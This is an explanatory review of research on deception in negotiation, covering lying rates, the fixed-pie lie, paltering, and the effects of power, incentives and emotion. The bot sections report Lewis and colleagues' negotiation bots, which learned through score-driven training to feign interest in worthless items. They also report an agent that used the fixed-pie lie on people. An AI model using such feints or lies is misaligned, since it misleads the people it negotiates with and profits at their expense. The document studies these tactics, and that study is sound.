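| O'Connor and Carnevale | Role-play with several issues | Misrepresenting a common-value issue | Negotiations | 28% |
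| Murnighan and colleagues | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Both a false statement and an uncorrected mistake | Experienced negotiators | 34% |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | Message to a rival tour company | Understating one's plans | Senders | 57%, or 61% of those with room to lie |
| Mason and colleagues | Chat about a car with a faulty transmission | Hiding or denying the fault when asked | Sellers | 46% or 86%, depending on what sellers had read about other people's honesty |
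| Volkema and colleagues | Two-week lease negotiation by e-mail | Any of several tactics, including exaggerated offers | Negotiations | 94% |
| Peters | Lawyers' estimates about their own cases | Lies about material facts | Negotiations without a mediator | 23% |
| Hinshaw and Alberts | Imagined settlement talks | Agreeing to conceal the client's good health | Lawyers | 30% |

Deception rates can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count deceptive messages or negotiations with at least one lie. Suppose each message independently has a 13% chance of being deceptive. The chance that a negotiator deceives at least once in n messages is then 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four messages and 94% for twenty. In practice, some people lie repeatedly and others never do, so the rate would climb more slowly. But if researchers count every negotiation with at least one lie, a two-week e-mail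 exchange will still tend to look more dishonest than a short game.

Counting negotiations instead of negotiators also gives a higher rate of deception. If negotiators pair up at random and 30% of them lie, 51% of the pairs will include at least one liar.

How often negotiators deceive depends just as much on how often they have the opportunity. Suppose one used-car seller in five knows of a hidden fault in the car, and half of those sellers conceal it. A researcher who gave every seller a car with a known fault, as in the hidden-defect experiments, would report a deception rate of 50%, although only 10% of ordinary sales would involve this kind of deception.

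Definitions of deception also differ in what they exclude. Peters asked only about serious factual lies, so his 23% excludes a lawyer who claimed that her client would never accept less than $50,000 when he would have taken $30,000. The tour-company study did not count silence as deception, but silence was what the client requested in the lawyers' survey.

Negotiators may also lie less when the other side can check. Reilly notes that independent sources can usually disprove a false claim about a rival bidder, whereas nobody can look up another person's reservation price. Similarly, a mechanic can expose a car seller who denies a fault, but not one who invents a minimum price. Experiments that rule out checking, as the tour game did, probably produce more lies about facts than markets where buyers can check.

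The effect of stakes is harder to predict. Rees and colleagues conclude that people lie more when they have more to gain. But the largest deals often involve written contracts, lawyers and companies that expect to do business again, and Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton that lying can hurt someone who negotiates repeatedly with the same people. We can't convert a laboratory rate into a rate for real deals with a simple adjustment.

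### Estimating deception in real negotiations

Measuring deception in a real negotiation requires a record of what each side said and reliable evidence of what each side knew. Most negotiations are private, as Reilly points out, so even a record of what was said is rare. Experimenters know what each side knew because they wrote the briefings, but a real seller may never have told anyone the lowest price she would accept.

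Negotiators sometimes discover later that they were deceived. In 1994, the manufacturer Textron told the United Auto Workers during contract talks that it had no intention of giving work to nonunion subcontractors. After the union signed, Textron announced that it would do so, and it emerged that the company had planned this all along. The union sued and lost. The court held that the union should have sought a clause on subcontracting if the issue was important to it.

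Cases like this prove that serious deception happens in large deals, but they are not enough to estimate how often it happens. People learn of them only when the truth comes out and someone has a reason to pursue it. Successful lies about a bottom line go unreported, as do the many negotiations in which everyone told the truth.

The lawyers' average of 23% is therefore one of the few figures about real negotiations. It could be too low, since lawyers cannot count lies they never noticed and may forget their own. It could also be too high if they remember dishonest opponents better than honest ones, or mistake honest disagreements for lies. The figure covers only lawyers and serious lies about facts. If it is accurate, the share of their negotiations with any deception, including bluffs about limits, must be at least as large.

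The experiments suggest that a large share of people, often more than half, will deceive when they know something the other side doesn't, gain by hiding it and face little risk of exposure. But in the tour game, 40 of the 103 players who had room to lie gave an honest number, although lying carried no penalty and the rival couldn't check. A used-car buyer can't infer from these results how likely the seller is to lie, but he can ask specifically about faults, have a mechanic check the answer, and give little weight to the seller's stated minimum.

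## Whether deception improves the deal

When price is the only issue, a successful lie moves money from one side to the other. In the car sale, the seller's lie about her minimum price earned her $750 at the buyer's expense. When there are several issues, a lie can also change the two sides' total gain. The liar can therefore do better from a deal that is worse overall, or both sides can end up worse off.

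### Pretending to give something up

Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate have to agree on a start date and a salary. A June start is worth 20 points to each of them, a July start 10 and an August start nothing. They also have 40 points of salary to divide. If both are open about what they want, they choose June, split the salary evenly and get 40 points each.

Now suppose that, before saying anything about dates, the candidate learns that the recruiter wants June. She tells him she was counting on August because she had planned to travel. After some hesitation, she "gives up" the trip and asks for a better salary in return. The recruiter thinks she has made a sacrifice, so he gives her 30 of the 40 salary points.

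| What happens | Start | Candidate | Recruiter | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | June | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The feint works | June | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| The recruiter believes her and suggests meeting halfway | July | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The talks fail | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the deception works, the joint total stays at 80 and only the split changes. But the recruiter may take her story literally and suggest July to accommodate her. She can hardly say she prefers June without contradicting herself, so they agree on July, split the salary evenly and lose 10 points each.

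The feint is therefore a gamble. If it works half the time and leads to an agreement on July the other half, the candidate averages 40 points, the same as if she had been honest, while the recruiter averages 30. If every failure ends in an impasse instead, she needs the feint to work more than four times in five to average more than 40.

The trick is believable because people expect the other side to want the opposite of what they want, an error known as the fixed-pie bias. A recruiter who is told that the candidate prefers August hears roughly what he expected. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators fail to notice when their interests are completely compatible, and so settle for a worse deal. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on such deals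 and found the problem pervasive.

This bias also means honest negotiators don't always reach 80 points. Two people who each assume the other wants a late start might settle on July without either of them lying.

### What the trick earned in practice

O'Connor and Carnevale found this trick in 28% of their laboratory negotiations, in two versions. Some participants actively misstated their preference, as the candidate did. Others kept quiet when the other side happened to offer what they wanted. In the example, the recruiter might propose June first, and the candidate might accept as if she were doing him a favour. This passive version is safer for her because the recruiter has already offered June, so her silence is unlikely to leave them both with July.

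Negotiators who cared mainly about their own result were more likely to use the tactic. It was less common when both parties had realised they wanted the same thing, presumably because a pretended conflict is then hard to make convincing.

Using the tactic led to favourable outcomes. However, the best predictor of those outcomes was how much negotiators aspired to get, not how accurately they perceived the other side's interests. Since participants chose whether to lie, some of the apparent benefit may have come from ambition.

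Evidence from less structured talks is similar. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch examined a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and confirmed that dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair. This study also compares people who chose to lie with people who chose not to.

### Making every issue look like a conflict

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a negotiator could lie about every issue at once, rather than just one as the candidate did. They looked for the false preferences that would earn the liar the most while the other side still believed the deal was fair and efficient. A deal is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

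Let aᵢ be the true value of issue i to the liar, āᵢ the value the liar claims, and bᵢ its value to the other side. The liar receives a share xᵢ of each issue and the other side receives yᵢ. The liar then tries to make Σaᵢxᵢ, the real gain, as large as possible while keeping the apparent gain no larger than the other side's:

Σāᵢxᵢ ≤ Σbᵢyᵢ

In Gratch and colleagues' model, each side ranks the issues, which are all the same size. If the liar knows the other side's ranking, the best lie is to claim the same one. The researchers call this the "fixed-pie lie" because it makes the two sides' interests look completely opposed, as people already tend to assume they are.

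In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him one apple and all the oranges, which is worth $20 to each. If she claims to like all fruit equally, three pieces each looks fair. She then takes the apples, worth $30 to her, and leaves him the oranges, worth $15 to him.

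The lie raises the joint total from $40 to $45, although the man loses $5. The third apple is worth twice as much to the woman as to him, and the honest pair had given up $5 of joint value to keep their gains equal.

The total can also fall. Suppose two sides rank five divisible issues in exactly opposite order, so that the issue worth 5 points to one side is worth 1 to the other, and so on. The fixed-pie lie then benefits the liar but slightly lowers the total.

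| Case | Liar | Other side | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, both honest | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Fruit, with the lie | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| Five issues, both honest | 10.5 points | 10.5 points | 21 points |
| Five issues, with the lie | 12.75 points | 7.5 points | 20.25 points |

Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 possible pairs of rankings on five issues. The lie never left the liar worse off. But they assumed that the liar already knew the other side's ranking, and that the other side told the truth, believed what it heard and accepted any deal that looked fair.

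Lying helped less reliably when the simulated liar first had to ask about the other side's preferences and state some of its own in return. At some points in this exchange, honesty earned more. A negotiator who claims too early to love apples may discover that the other side doesn't want them, and then has to take the apples or admit the lie. The fixed-pie lie did best once the liar had learned the other side's whole ranking.

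### Testing the lie on people

To test whether people would be deceived, Gratch and colleagues asked 75 online participants to imagine negotiating over a basket of fruit. Each participant read one of three dialogues, all ending with the same offer. In one, the opponent claimed to share the participant's preferences. In another, the opponent honestly stated different preferences, and in the third, the opponent revealed nothing.

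After the lie, 88% of participants accepted the offer, compared with 58% after the honest statements and 56% when they received no information. They also rated the offer fairer after the lie, at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 2.8 after the honest statements. The honest statements revealed the true preferences, so participants could see that the opponent was keeping most of the benefit.

However, the honest opponent in this test made the same lopsided offer. Participants might have accepted an even split from an honest negotiator just as readily as the liar's offer. So the experiment shows that the lie can disguise a selfish offer, but not that a liar reaches more deals than someone who is honest and fair.

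Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (*Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, 2017) then had a software agent use the lie in live negotiations with people. The agent won more points while appearing fair and honest. In a second study, they made the agent push for more, and it still gained a lot in the short term, but its opponents were dissatisfied. The lie seems to make the agent look fair only up to a point, and an opponent who feels cheated may refuse to deal again or seek revenge.

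As a defence, Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing a different deal that should be equally good for the other side if their claims are true. The man with the fruit could offer to take the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. The recruiter could offer the candidate August at the same salary and see whether she looks pleased. The risk is that a liar might accept, giving up points to save face, and both would then be stuck with August.

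### Bots that asked for things they didn't want

Software can learn the same kind of feint without anyone programming it. In an early example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks on 5,808 negotiations in which people divided books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, which totalled 10 points. Both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

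The first bots only imitated what people had written, and they compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues improved them in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a bot practised against a copy of the imitation bot, and training strengthened the choices that led to higher scores. With rollouts, a bot generated ten possible messages at each turn, simulated how the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the message with the best average result.

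Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their bots first showed interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by conceding it. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth points to the bot, 5 each. It began by asking for everything except the ball. When the human partner refused, it asked for just the hats, and the human agreed. The bot scored 10 and the human scored 6.

No other division of those items would have produced a joint total higher than 16, so the feint didn't lower the pair's total, though it may have helped the bot get both hats instead of one. The human wasn't entirely candid either, objecting that the ball wouldn't be worth anything when it was worth 2 points.

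The researchers suggest that training for a high score could encourage deception, because a bot that picks messages by their expected score will send a deceptive one if it scores best. A bot that only imitates people is unlikely to do this, since people were generally honest in the original conversations.

The bots' results against people also show why a good deal differs from a good average. The last column is the sum of the two average scores.

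| Training | Talks ending in a deal | Bot's score per deal | Bot's score, all talks | Human's score, all talks | Joint total, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The bot with both kinds of training earned much more per deal than the imitation bot, but so many talks failed that its overall average was slightly lower. Its human partners did considerably worse. People often chose to get zero points rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the bots could not have learned this by practising against a compliant copy.

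These losses can't be blamed on deception alone. The more aggressive bots also tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and sometimes began a message with "deal" before making a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues did not separate the effect of feigned interest from that of hard bargaining.

### Misleading people with true statements

Rogers and colleagues did isolate the effect of deception in their experiments on paltering, by deciding in advance who would deceive.

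In a survey of executives, 52% said that they paltered (misled with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations, 57% that they misled by omission that often, and 21% that they told outright lies that often. The only other answer was "few", so we can't tell from these figures how many executives never did it. When they paltered, 88% said, it was to get a better deal. Almost a third considered their own paltering honest, but only 5% thought that of their outright lies.

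People will accept a lower chance of a sale to avoid telling an outright lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to answer a car buyer's question about past problems. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale. One group could instead tell an outright lie, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% did. The other group could palter, or mislead with true statements, which raised it to only 60%, yet 71% did.

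The face-to-face experiment tested how deception affected prices. In it, 80 students sold a piece of land to a buyer working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial use, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about commercial development, the buyer admitted the plan, claimed to be planning housing, or said, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

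Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. The buyer always wrote $60 million, and the price was the midpoint between the two figures.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Seller's average minimum | Price at the midpoint | Honesty rating once sellers knew (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | $56.8 million | 6.0 |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million | $53.2 million | 3.0 |
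| Outright lie | 3% | $45.2 million | $52.6 million | 2.3 |

Both kinds of deception saved the buyer around $4 million, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so ambition can't explain the gain, though it might in the study by O'Connor and Carnevale.

But this experiment was a poor test of whether deception makes talks fail. The buyer always wrote the highest price in the permitted range, so a deal followed unless the seller asked for more. Three sellers did, and all three had learned the truth about the land from an honest buyer, which made agreement harder. Rogers and colleagues treated these sellers' figures as $60 million in the analysis.

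### When failed talks cancel the gain

In a later experiment, real participants played both roles in an online chat, and either side could refuse a deal. The seller's limit was $38 million and the buyer's was $60 million, so every deal created a surplus of $22 million. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Ninety-eight pairs remained in the analysis.

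Among the pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made 16% more profit than buyers in the honest group. But 15% of pairs in the paltering group failed to agree, compared with 2% in the honest group. Once the researchers included the failed negotiations, the buyers' average profits were almost identical.

The sellers' results follow from the same figures, because whatever the buyer doesn't get from the $22 million goes to the seller.

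| Average across all pairs | Buyers told to be honest | Buyers told to palter |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's profit | $10.5 million | $10.6 million |
| Seller's profit | About $11.1 million | About $8.1 million |
| Joint total | About $21.6 million | About $18.7 million |

Paltering therefore cost the average seller about $3 million and gained the average buyer almost nothing. Most of the seller's loss came from negotiations that failed.

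This is the clearest evidence that deception can lower the joint total, but it rests on only eight failed negotiations, seven in the paltering group and one in the honest group. Many buyers also ignored their instructions. Only 51% of those told to be honest gave an honest answer about their plans, and 20% paltered. When the researchers grouped buyers by what they actually said, 6 of the 48 palterers and 2 of the 28 honest buyers failed to agree, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable than the one between assigned groups, because buyers who palter against instructions may differ from other buyers in other ways.

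It is also unclear why paltering would make these talks fail. The sellers it fooled thought their land was less valuable, which should have made them easier to satisfy. Some sellers may have noticed the buyer dodging the question and become wary. The talks were also supposed to last only eight minutes, so evasive answers may have used up time the pair needed to agree on a price.

### How people judge paltering once they find out

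Before learning the truth, the students selling land trusted deceptive buyers about as much as honest ones and were about as willing to negotiate with them again. Once they learned of the deception, their willingness fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had paltered or lied. In a separate online study, 155 participants judged a buyer who had paltered to be just as unethical as one who had lied.

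Palterers don't seem to expect this. In the chat experiment, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning about the buyers' plans. Buyers could say their statements were true, but sellers cared that they had been misled. Paltering also seems worse in reply to a direct question than when volunteered. Even people who imagined themselves as the palterer rated it as less ethical when the other side had asked.

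An executive who palters (misleads with true statements) because it feels more honest than lying may risk her reputation just as much as if she lied, without earning more. In the face-to-face experiment, lying outright worked at least as well as paltering.

### Whether the paltering data are reliable

Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School was one of the five researchers behind the paltering studies. In 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson used their blog, Data Colada, to present evidence of data tampering in four papers that she had co-authored. Journals retracted the papers, and Gino sued the three bloggers and Harvard. The paltering paper was not one of the four, but the bloggers also wrote that they believed many more of her papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens".

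The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's 143 co-authors where the data in all their joint papers with her came from. In its entry on the paltering paper, *Living #49*, Rogers, Norton and Schweitzer say that Gino helped collect data for the survey of executives but for none of the other seven studies. Zeckhauser, the remaining co-author, said he didn't know. Rogers says he still has the survey data and has posted them online.

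The project published these answers without checking them. If they are right, the experiments on price, impasse and reputation don't depend on data that Gino collected. The 52% figure for paltering does, so it deserves extra caution, beyond the usual doubts about asking people how often they mislead others.

### How lies shrink the total

Deception can lower the joint total without causing an impasse if it hides a possible trade. In the car sale, the winter tyres are worth $300 more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer might pretend not to want them, hoping the seller will include them for free. If she believes him, she may keep them. They still agree on the car, and neither notices that they have lost $300 between them.

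A lie can make negotiators miss a trade that would benefit both sides, but the evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Rogers and colleagues assigned deception at random, but their negotiators had only a price to settle, so there were no trades to miss. O'Connor and Carnevale studied lies about a shared interest in a negotiation with other issues to trade against it, but their participants chose whether to lie. Research on lose-lose agreements shows that people often miss shared interests even when nobody misleads them, so researchers can't attribute every inefficient deal to a lie.

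The fruit example also shows that deception does not always waste value. A liar who knows exactly what the other side wants can steer each item to whoever values it more, then keep most of the benefit. A liar who knows less is more likely to ask for the wrong thing or talk the other side out of a useful trade.

Finally, some lies produce deals that shouldn't happen. Rogers and colleagues note that deception may reduce impasses when no price would suit both sides. Suppose the used car has a hidden fault, and the buyer would pay only $5,500 if he knew about it. The dealer has offered $6,000, so the seller should sell to the dealer. If she hides the fault and the buyer pays $7,000, she gains $1,000 over the dealer's offer. But the buyer pays $1,500 more than the car is worth to him, so together they are $500 worse off than if the talks had failed.

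## How incentives, power and private information affect lying

The same person may lie in one negotiation but not in the next. To find out why, researchers have varied how much a negotiator can gain, how strong her position is and what she knows that the other side doesn't. Larger gains generally lead to more lying. The results on power contradict each other. Deception requires private information, because nobody can mislead a person who already knows the truth.

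### Larger prizes

Suppose a lie would raise a negotiator's chance of winning a prize by 20 percentage points. The lie is worth 20 cents on average if the prize is $1, and $20 if the prize is $100. Someone who would give up at most $5 to avoid lying can be expected to tell the truth for the $1 prize and lie for the $100 prize.

In Tenbrunsel's 1998 study, *Misrepresentation and expectations of misrepresentation in an ethical dilemma*, negotiators with a chance to win $100 were more likely to misrepresent their information than those with a chance to win $1, according to a later summary by Rees and colleagues, who include Tenbrunsel.

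A negotiator's own prize also affected how much misrepresentation she expected from her opponent. Tenbrunsel calls these "motivated expectations". They give someone tempted to lie an excuse, because she can tell herself that the other side is about to lie too.

The opponent's prize changed how much misrepresentation negotiators expected, but not how much they engaged in themselves. If people lied mainly to protect themselves, they should have lied more to an opponent with a strong motive to deceive them, but Tenbrunsel found only modest support for that idea. In the car-sale experiments by Mason, Wiley and Ames, however, sellers deceived more after reading that other people saw negotiation as a game. Perhaps a belief about what is normal loosens people's standards more than a belief about one opponent's motives does.

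The usual explanation for why a large prize might increase lying is that negotiators weigh the gain against the risk and the guilt. Rees and colleagues suggest instead that a prize makes people think about themselves, so they stop noticing the ethical side of the decision. Both explanations predict more lying for $100, so Tenbrunsel's result doesn't favor either.

A 2009 study by Kern and Chugh, which Rees and colleagues describe, offers some support for the second. Negotiators who saw the outcome as a possible loss lied more than those who saw it as a possible gain, but only under time pressure. If the extra lies had come from careful calculation, giving people more time should not have removed them. But the experiment changed how people saw the stakes, not how large they were.

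It seems harder to make people truthful by paying them than to tempt them to lie. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* quotes earlier researchers who offered bonuses for truthfulness and concluded that no bonus would work in the short term at a reasonable cost. Buyers in that earlier research misstated their valuations by bidding less than their maximum, and sellers by asking for more than their minimum. People may feel less guilty about a low bid than about a lie, because a low bid is not a false statement, so a bonus that fails to stop low bids might still stop some lies.

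### Lying from a weak position

A negotiator in a weak position can't easily threaten to walk away, and she may lie because she has no better way to influence the other side. *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* (Koning, Steinel and colleagues, 2011) tested this in two experiments with students at Leiden University.

In each game, a proposer offered a division of 100 chips, and a responder accepted or refused it. In the first experiment, all 90 students were responders. Each chip was worth €0.08 to them and €0.04 to the proposer, who supposedly didn't know that the responder's chips were worth more. Before the offer, the responder sent one of two ready-made messages, which either gave the true value or falsely said that the chips were worth the same to both.

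The lie could be profitable for the responder. A proposer who wanted both players to earn the same would offer 33 chips if he knew the truth, giving each about €2.67. If he believed the chips were worth the same to both, he would offer 50, and the responder would earn €4.

The researchers varied the responder's power by changing how much each side kept if she refused an offer. If she refused 30 chips from a strong position, she still got 27 of them, while the proposer got only 7 of his 70. From a weak position, she got 3 and he got 63, so threatening to refuse was nearly useless.

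The second experiment used the same game but made some students proposers. Their chips were also worth twice as much as the other player's, and they too could claim that the values were equal, which would make a selfish offer look fairer.

| Players | Lied from a weak position | Lied from a strong position |
|---|---|---|
| Responders, first experiment | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Responders, second experiment | 17 of 21 (81%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
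| Proposers, second experiment | 12 of 22 (55%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |

Weakness made responders lie more but had no clear effect on how much proposers lied. Weak proposers offered more instead, an average of 56 chips compared with 35 from strong proposers. Koning and colleagues conclude that people treat deception as one means among several. A weak proposer could make refusal less likely by offering more, while a weak responder had little to use besides her message. Compared with strong responders, weak responders also said that fear of a low offer had more influence on their choice of message.

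The experiments made lying unusually easy because the other player was a computer program, nobody could expose the lie, and the false message was already written. Koning (2011) acknowledges in *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining* that power might have the opposite effect outside the laboratory. The design changed only the benefit of lying, whereas a powerful person in a company might also be better at hiding lies. If the benefit stayed high and the risk fell, the same reasoning would imply more lying by the powerful.

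People also seem to forgive weak liars more readily. In another of Koning's experiments, 86 students were each offered 40 chips by a proposer. Some were told that there were 80 chips to divide, and others that there were 140. After accepting or refusing, they learned that there were 140. Students were about as willing to bargain again with a weak proposer who had lied (roughly 4.2 out of 7) as with one who had told the truth (roughly 4.1). For strong proposers, their willingness was 2.2 after a lie and 3.5 after the truth.

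### Evidence that the powerful lie more

Rees and colleagues conclude the opposite, that high-power negotiators bluff and lie more often than low-power ones, citing the ultimatum games of Boles, Croson and Murnighan. In those games, proposers could lie about the sum of money and responders about their outside option, so comparing the two roles mixes the effect of power with the effect of having different private information.

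Olekalns, Horan and Smith (2013), in *Maybe It's Right, Maybe It's Wrong*, also expected powerful negotiators to deceive more. They had 94 undergraduates negotiate nine issues in an employment contract, such as salary and vacation. They gave some students several attractive alternatives to the other party and gave others none. They also told some to pursue gains and others to limit losses.

Each student had one issue that was worth nothing to them. If an employer said that professional development days were important to her when they earned her no points, the researchers counted it as a lie of commission. If she offered to concede on those days in exchange for something else, without claiming to value them, they counted it as a lie of omission. The average negotiation contained 0.56 lies of commission and 0.81 lies of omission.

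Olekalns and colleagues acknowledge in their article that they found no overall effect of power on either kind of lie, although they write in the abstract that high power activated deception and low power inhibited it. Power mattered only in combination with the instructions and how much a student trusted the opponent. Some of these combinations don't fit the abstract. For example, lies of commission were most common among weak negotiators who were trying to limit losses and thought the opponent meant well.

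The evidence for these combinations is also weak. The researchers measured five kinds of trust and tested each with power, with the instructions and with both together. That makes more than 20 tests for each kind of lie, so about one in each set would look significant by chance.

Trust did not have a consistent effect either. *Loose with the truth* (Olekalns and Smith, 2007), an earlier negotiation study, found more deception when the other party seemed benevolent and trustworthy. Olekalns and Smith call this "opportunistic betrayal". In the 2013 study, students told more lies of commission to opponents they considered competent, but fewer lies of omission to opponents who seemed to share their goals.

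The clear result from one very simple game may be compatible with the weaker, mixed results from richer negotiations. Both sides of an employment negotiation can make offers and concessions, so they are in a similar position to Koning's proposers, and power had no clear effect on how often those proposers lied. If this explanation is right, weakness leads to lying mainly when someone has nothing else to offer. A job applicant who can only state her current salary and wait would be more tempted to inflate it than one who can trade salary for a later start date.

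### Facts the other side can't check

Negotiators can lie usefully only about facts that they know and the other side can neither see nor check before agreeing. If the true value had been printed on each of the responder's chips, there would have been no point in telling the proposer that they were worth €0.04. The liar also has to realise that the other side doesn't know. Van Beest (2011) lists this among the conditions that increase deception, citing Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003).

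Negotiators also depend on each other's answers, as Gaspar and colleagues point out, and have trouble telling when an answer is false. So lies about private facts often work, at least in the short term.

If a fact comes out only after the deal, a lie about it can still work, but the liar may be penalized later. Suppose a false claim about a car earns the seller $750, and exposure would cost her $2,000 in legal fees and compensation. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the lie loses her $250 on average. A bluff about her minimum price carries almost no such risk. Boles and colleagues found that players in the ultimatum games were more deceptive when their private information was never revealed.

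True and false claims about private facts sound alike, so honest people come under suspicion too. Students in Koning's study rated their suspicion at 5.0 out of 7 when told there were only 80 chips to divide, and at 3.3 when told there were 140.

Schweitzer and colleagues found that people respond to "cheap talk", the economists' term for free, unverifiable claims, although standard theory predicts that self-interested listeners will ignore it. In their tour-company game, the more tours a sender claimed to be planning, the more the rival expected, with a correlation of 0.44. Rivals were sceptical, but they doubted honest senders too much and liars too little, expecting 0.9 tours too many from honest senders and 2.0 too few from liars.

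### Seeing the negotiation as a contest

Schweitzer and colleagues also used this game to test whether competitive people lie more. They asked senders questions such as "What do you believe this negotiation is really about?" Two coders scored the answers from 1 (seeking only cooperation) to 7 (concerned only with winning).

Senders with more competitive scores were more likely to lie. The article reports that each extra point made a lie 12.3% more likely, but this doesn't match its odds ratio of 1.23, which means the odds rose by 23%. Since 57% of all senders lied, the odds ratio implies that roughly 40% of the most cooperative senders and 70% of the most competitive lied.

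Competitive senders also told bigger lies, though the link was weak. The correlation between the competitiveness score and the size of the lie was 0.21, so competitiveness accounted for about 4% of the variation. Part of the link may exist because competitive senders had more room to lie. The most competitive senders planned 6.4 tours on average, and the most cooperative planned 3.6. Nobody could claim fewer than one tour, so the most competitive senders could understate their plans by up to 5.4 tours on average, and the most cooperative by up to 2.6.

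Among the 103 senders with room to lie, the liars earned more and their rivals earned less.

| Average profit | Honest senders | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | $76,500 | $97,460 |
| Rival | $86,250 | $55,079 |
| Both companies | $162,750 | $152,540 |

The lie may not have caused all of this difference. Senders who planned more tours told bigger lies, and extra tours helped the sender and hurt the rival whether or not the sender lied about them. Lying seemed to benefit senders most when they planned many tours. Those who planned few tours and claimed even fewer earned slightly less than honest senders with similar plans, although this pattern could be due to chance.

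Koning found a similar link between people's general preferences and lying. Before an ultimatum game, 67 students chose between ways of sharing points with a stranger, such as 500 each or 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person. In the game, 89% of those who usually favoured themselves lied about the value of their chips, compared with 65% of those who usually chose equal shares. Among responders, whose chips were worth €0.08 each, the self-interested students claimed an average value of €0.031 and the others claimed €0.057.

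### Which effects are causal

Tenbrunsel's study varied the prizes and Koning's varied the balance of power, so the differences in lying between groups can be read as effects of those conditions. The results on trust, competitiveness and preferred ways of sharing are correlations, because researchers measured these attitudes and did not vary them. For example, a sender who had already decided to lie about his tours might justify the lie by describing the negotiation as a contest.

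The effect of incentives has the broadest support. Boles and colleagues found that proposers were most deceptive when their potential profits were largest, and Koning cites a 2005 study by Gneezy in which larger gains also led to more deception. Because different researchers found this using different tasks, the result is unlikely to depend on one experiment's design.

The evidence on power and private information is narrower. Weak responders lied more in both of Koning's experiments, but the same laboratory ran both with nearly the same game, and the effect ranged from 22 to 40 percentage points. The same three researchers conducted the 2000 and 2003 studies on private information. Several laboratories, including O'Connor and Carnevale's, have found a link between competitive aims and lying, but the tour-company study can't show that making a negotiation feel more cooperative would make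 people more honest.

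## How envy, anger and anticipated guilt affect lying

In experiments, envy and anger have both made people more likely to deceive. A car seller who is furious or envies the buyer may therefore be more likely to lie than another seller with the same car and the same offer from a dealer. Guilt has the opposite effect, and just expecting to feel it can be enough to keep people honest.

### How a feeling changes the decision

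In 2013, Gaspar and Schweitzer proposed the emotion deception model, which adds emotions to the usual weighing of gains and risks. It covers current emotions, which a negotiator feels while deciding whether to lie, and anticipated emotions, which she expects to feel afterwards. *Deception in Negotiation* (Yusainy, Hikmiah and colleagues, 2018) describes the two as equally crucial in the model.

A negotiator's current emotions may have nothing to do with the deal. *Multiplicity of emotions* (2008) distinguishes integral emotions, which the decision itself causes, from incidental ones, which come from elsewhere. A seller's anger at an insulting offer is integral, while her anger about a parking ticket that morning is incidental.

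Suppose a seller thinks that claiming a false minimum of $7,500 has an even chance of earning her $750, so the lie is worth $375 on average. She likes the buyer and would pay $400 to avoid feeling guilty about deceiving him, so she tells the truth. If anger makes her care less about him and she would pay only $300 to avoid the guilt, she lies. She also lies if the guilt is still $400 but she envies him and beating him would give her satisfaction worth $50. Anger and envy can therefore change her decision even when the money at stake stays the same.

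### Envying the other side

In *When Better Is Worse*, Moran and Schweitzer (2008) induced envy by having people compare themselves with someone who had done better. They concluded that envy increases the psychological benefits of deceiving someone and reduces the psychological costs.

The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Ethics May Be a Slippery Slope* describes two studies. In the first, participants imagined competing for a promotion and losing. Some then imagined negotiating with the winner, and others with someone else. Those who faced the winner were more willing to deceive. Everyone had imagined losing, so disappointment at losing can't explain the difference.

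This study's measure of deception was weak. Moran and Schweitzer used a shortened SINS scale, which asked participants to rate how likely they were to use eight tactics. According to Yusainy and colleagues, three of the eight were competitive bargaining tactics, such as inflated opening demands, so some of the extra "deception" may only have been harder bargaining. Participants also rated their intentions in an imaginary negotiation, not their actual behavior.

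The second study is better evidence because it recorded what people did. Participants divided a sum of money in an ultimatum game and could send the recipient a true or false message about how much there was. They were much more likely to deceive a recipient they envied. However, hearing that someone has done better can also cause resentment or a wish to even things up, which are hard to separate from envy.

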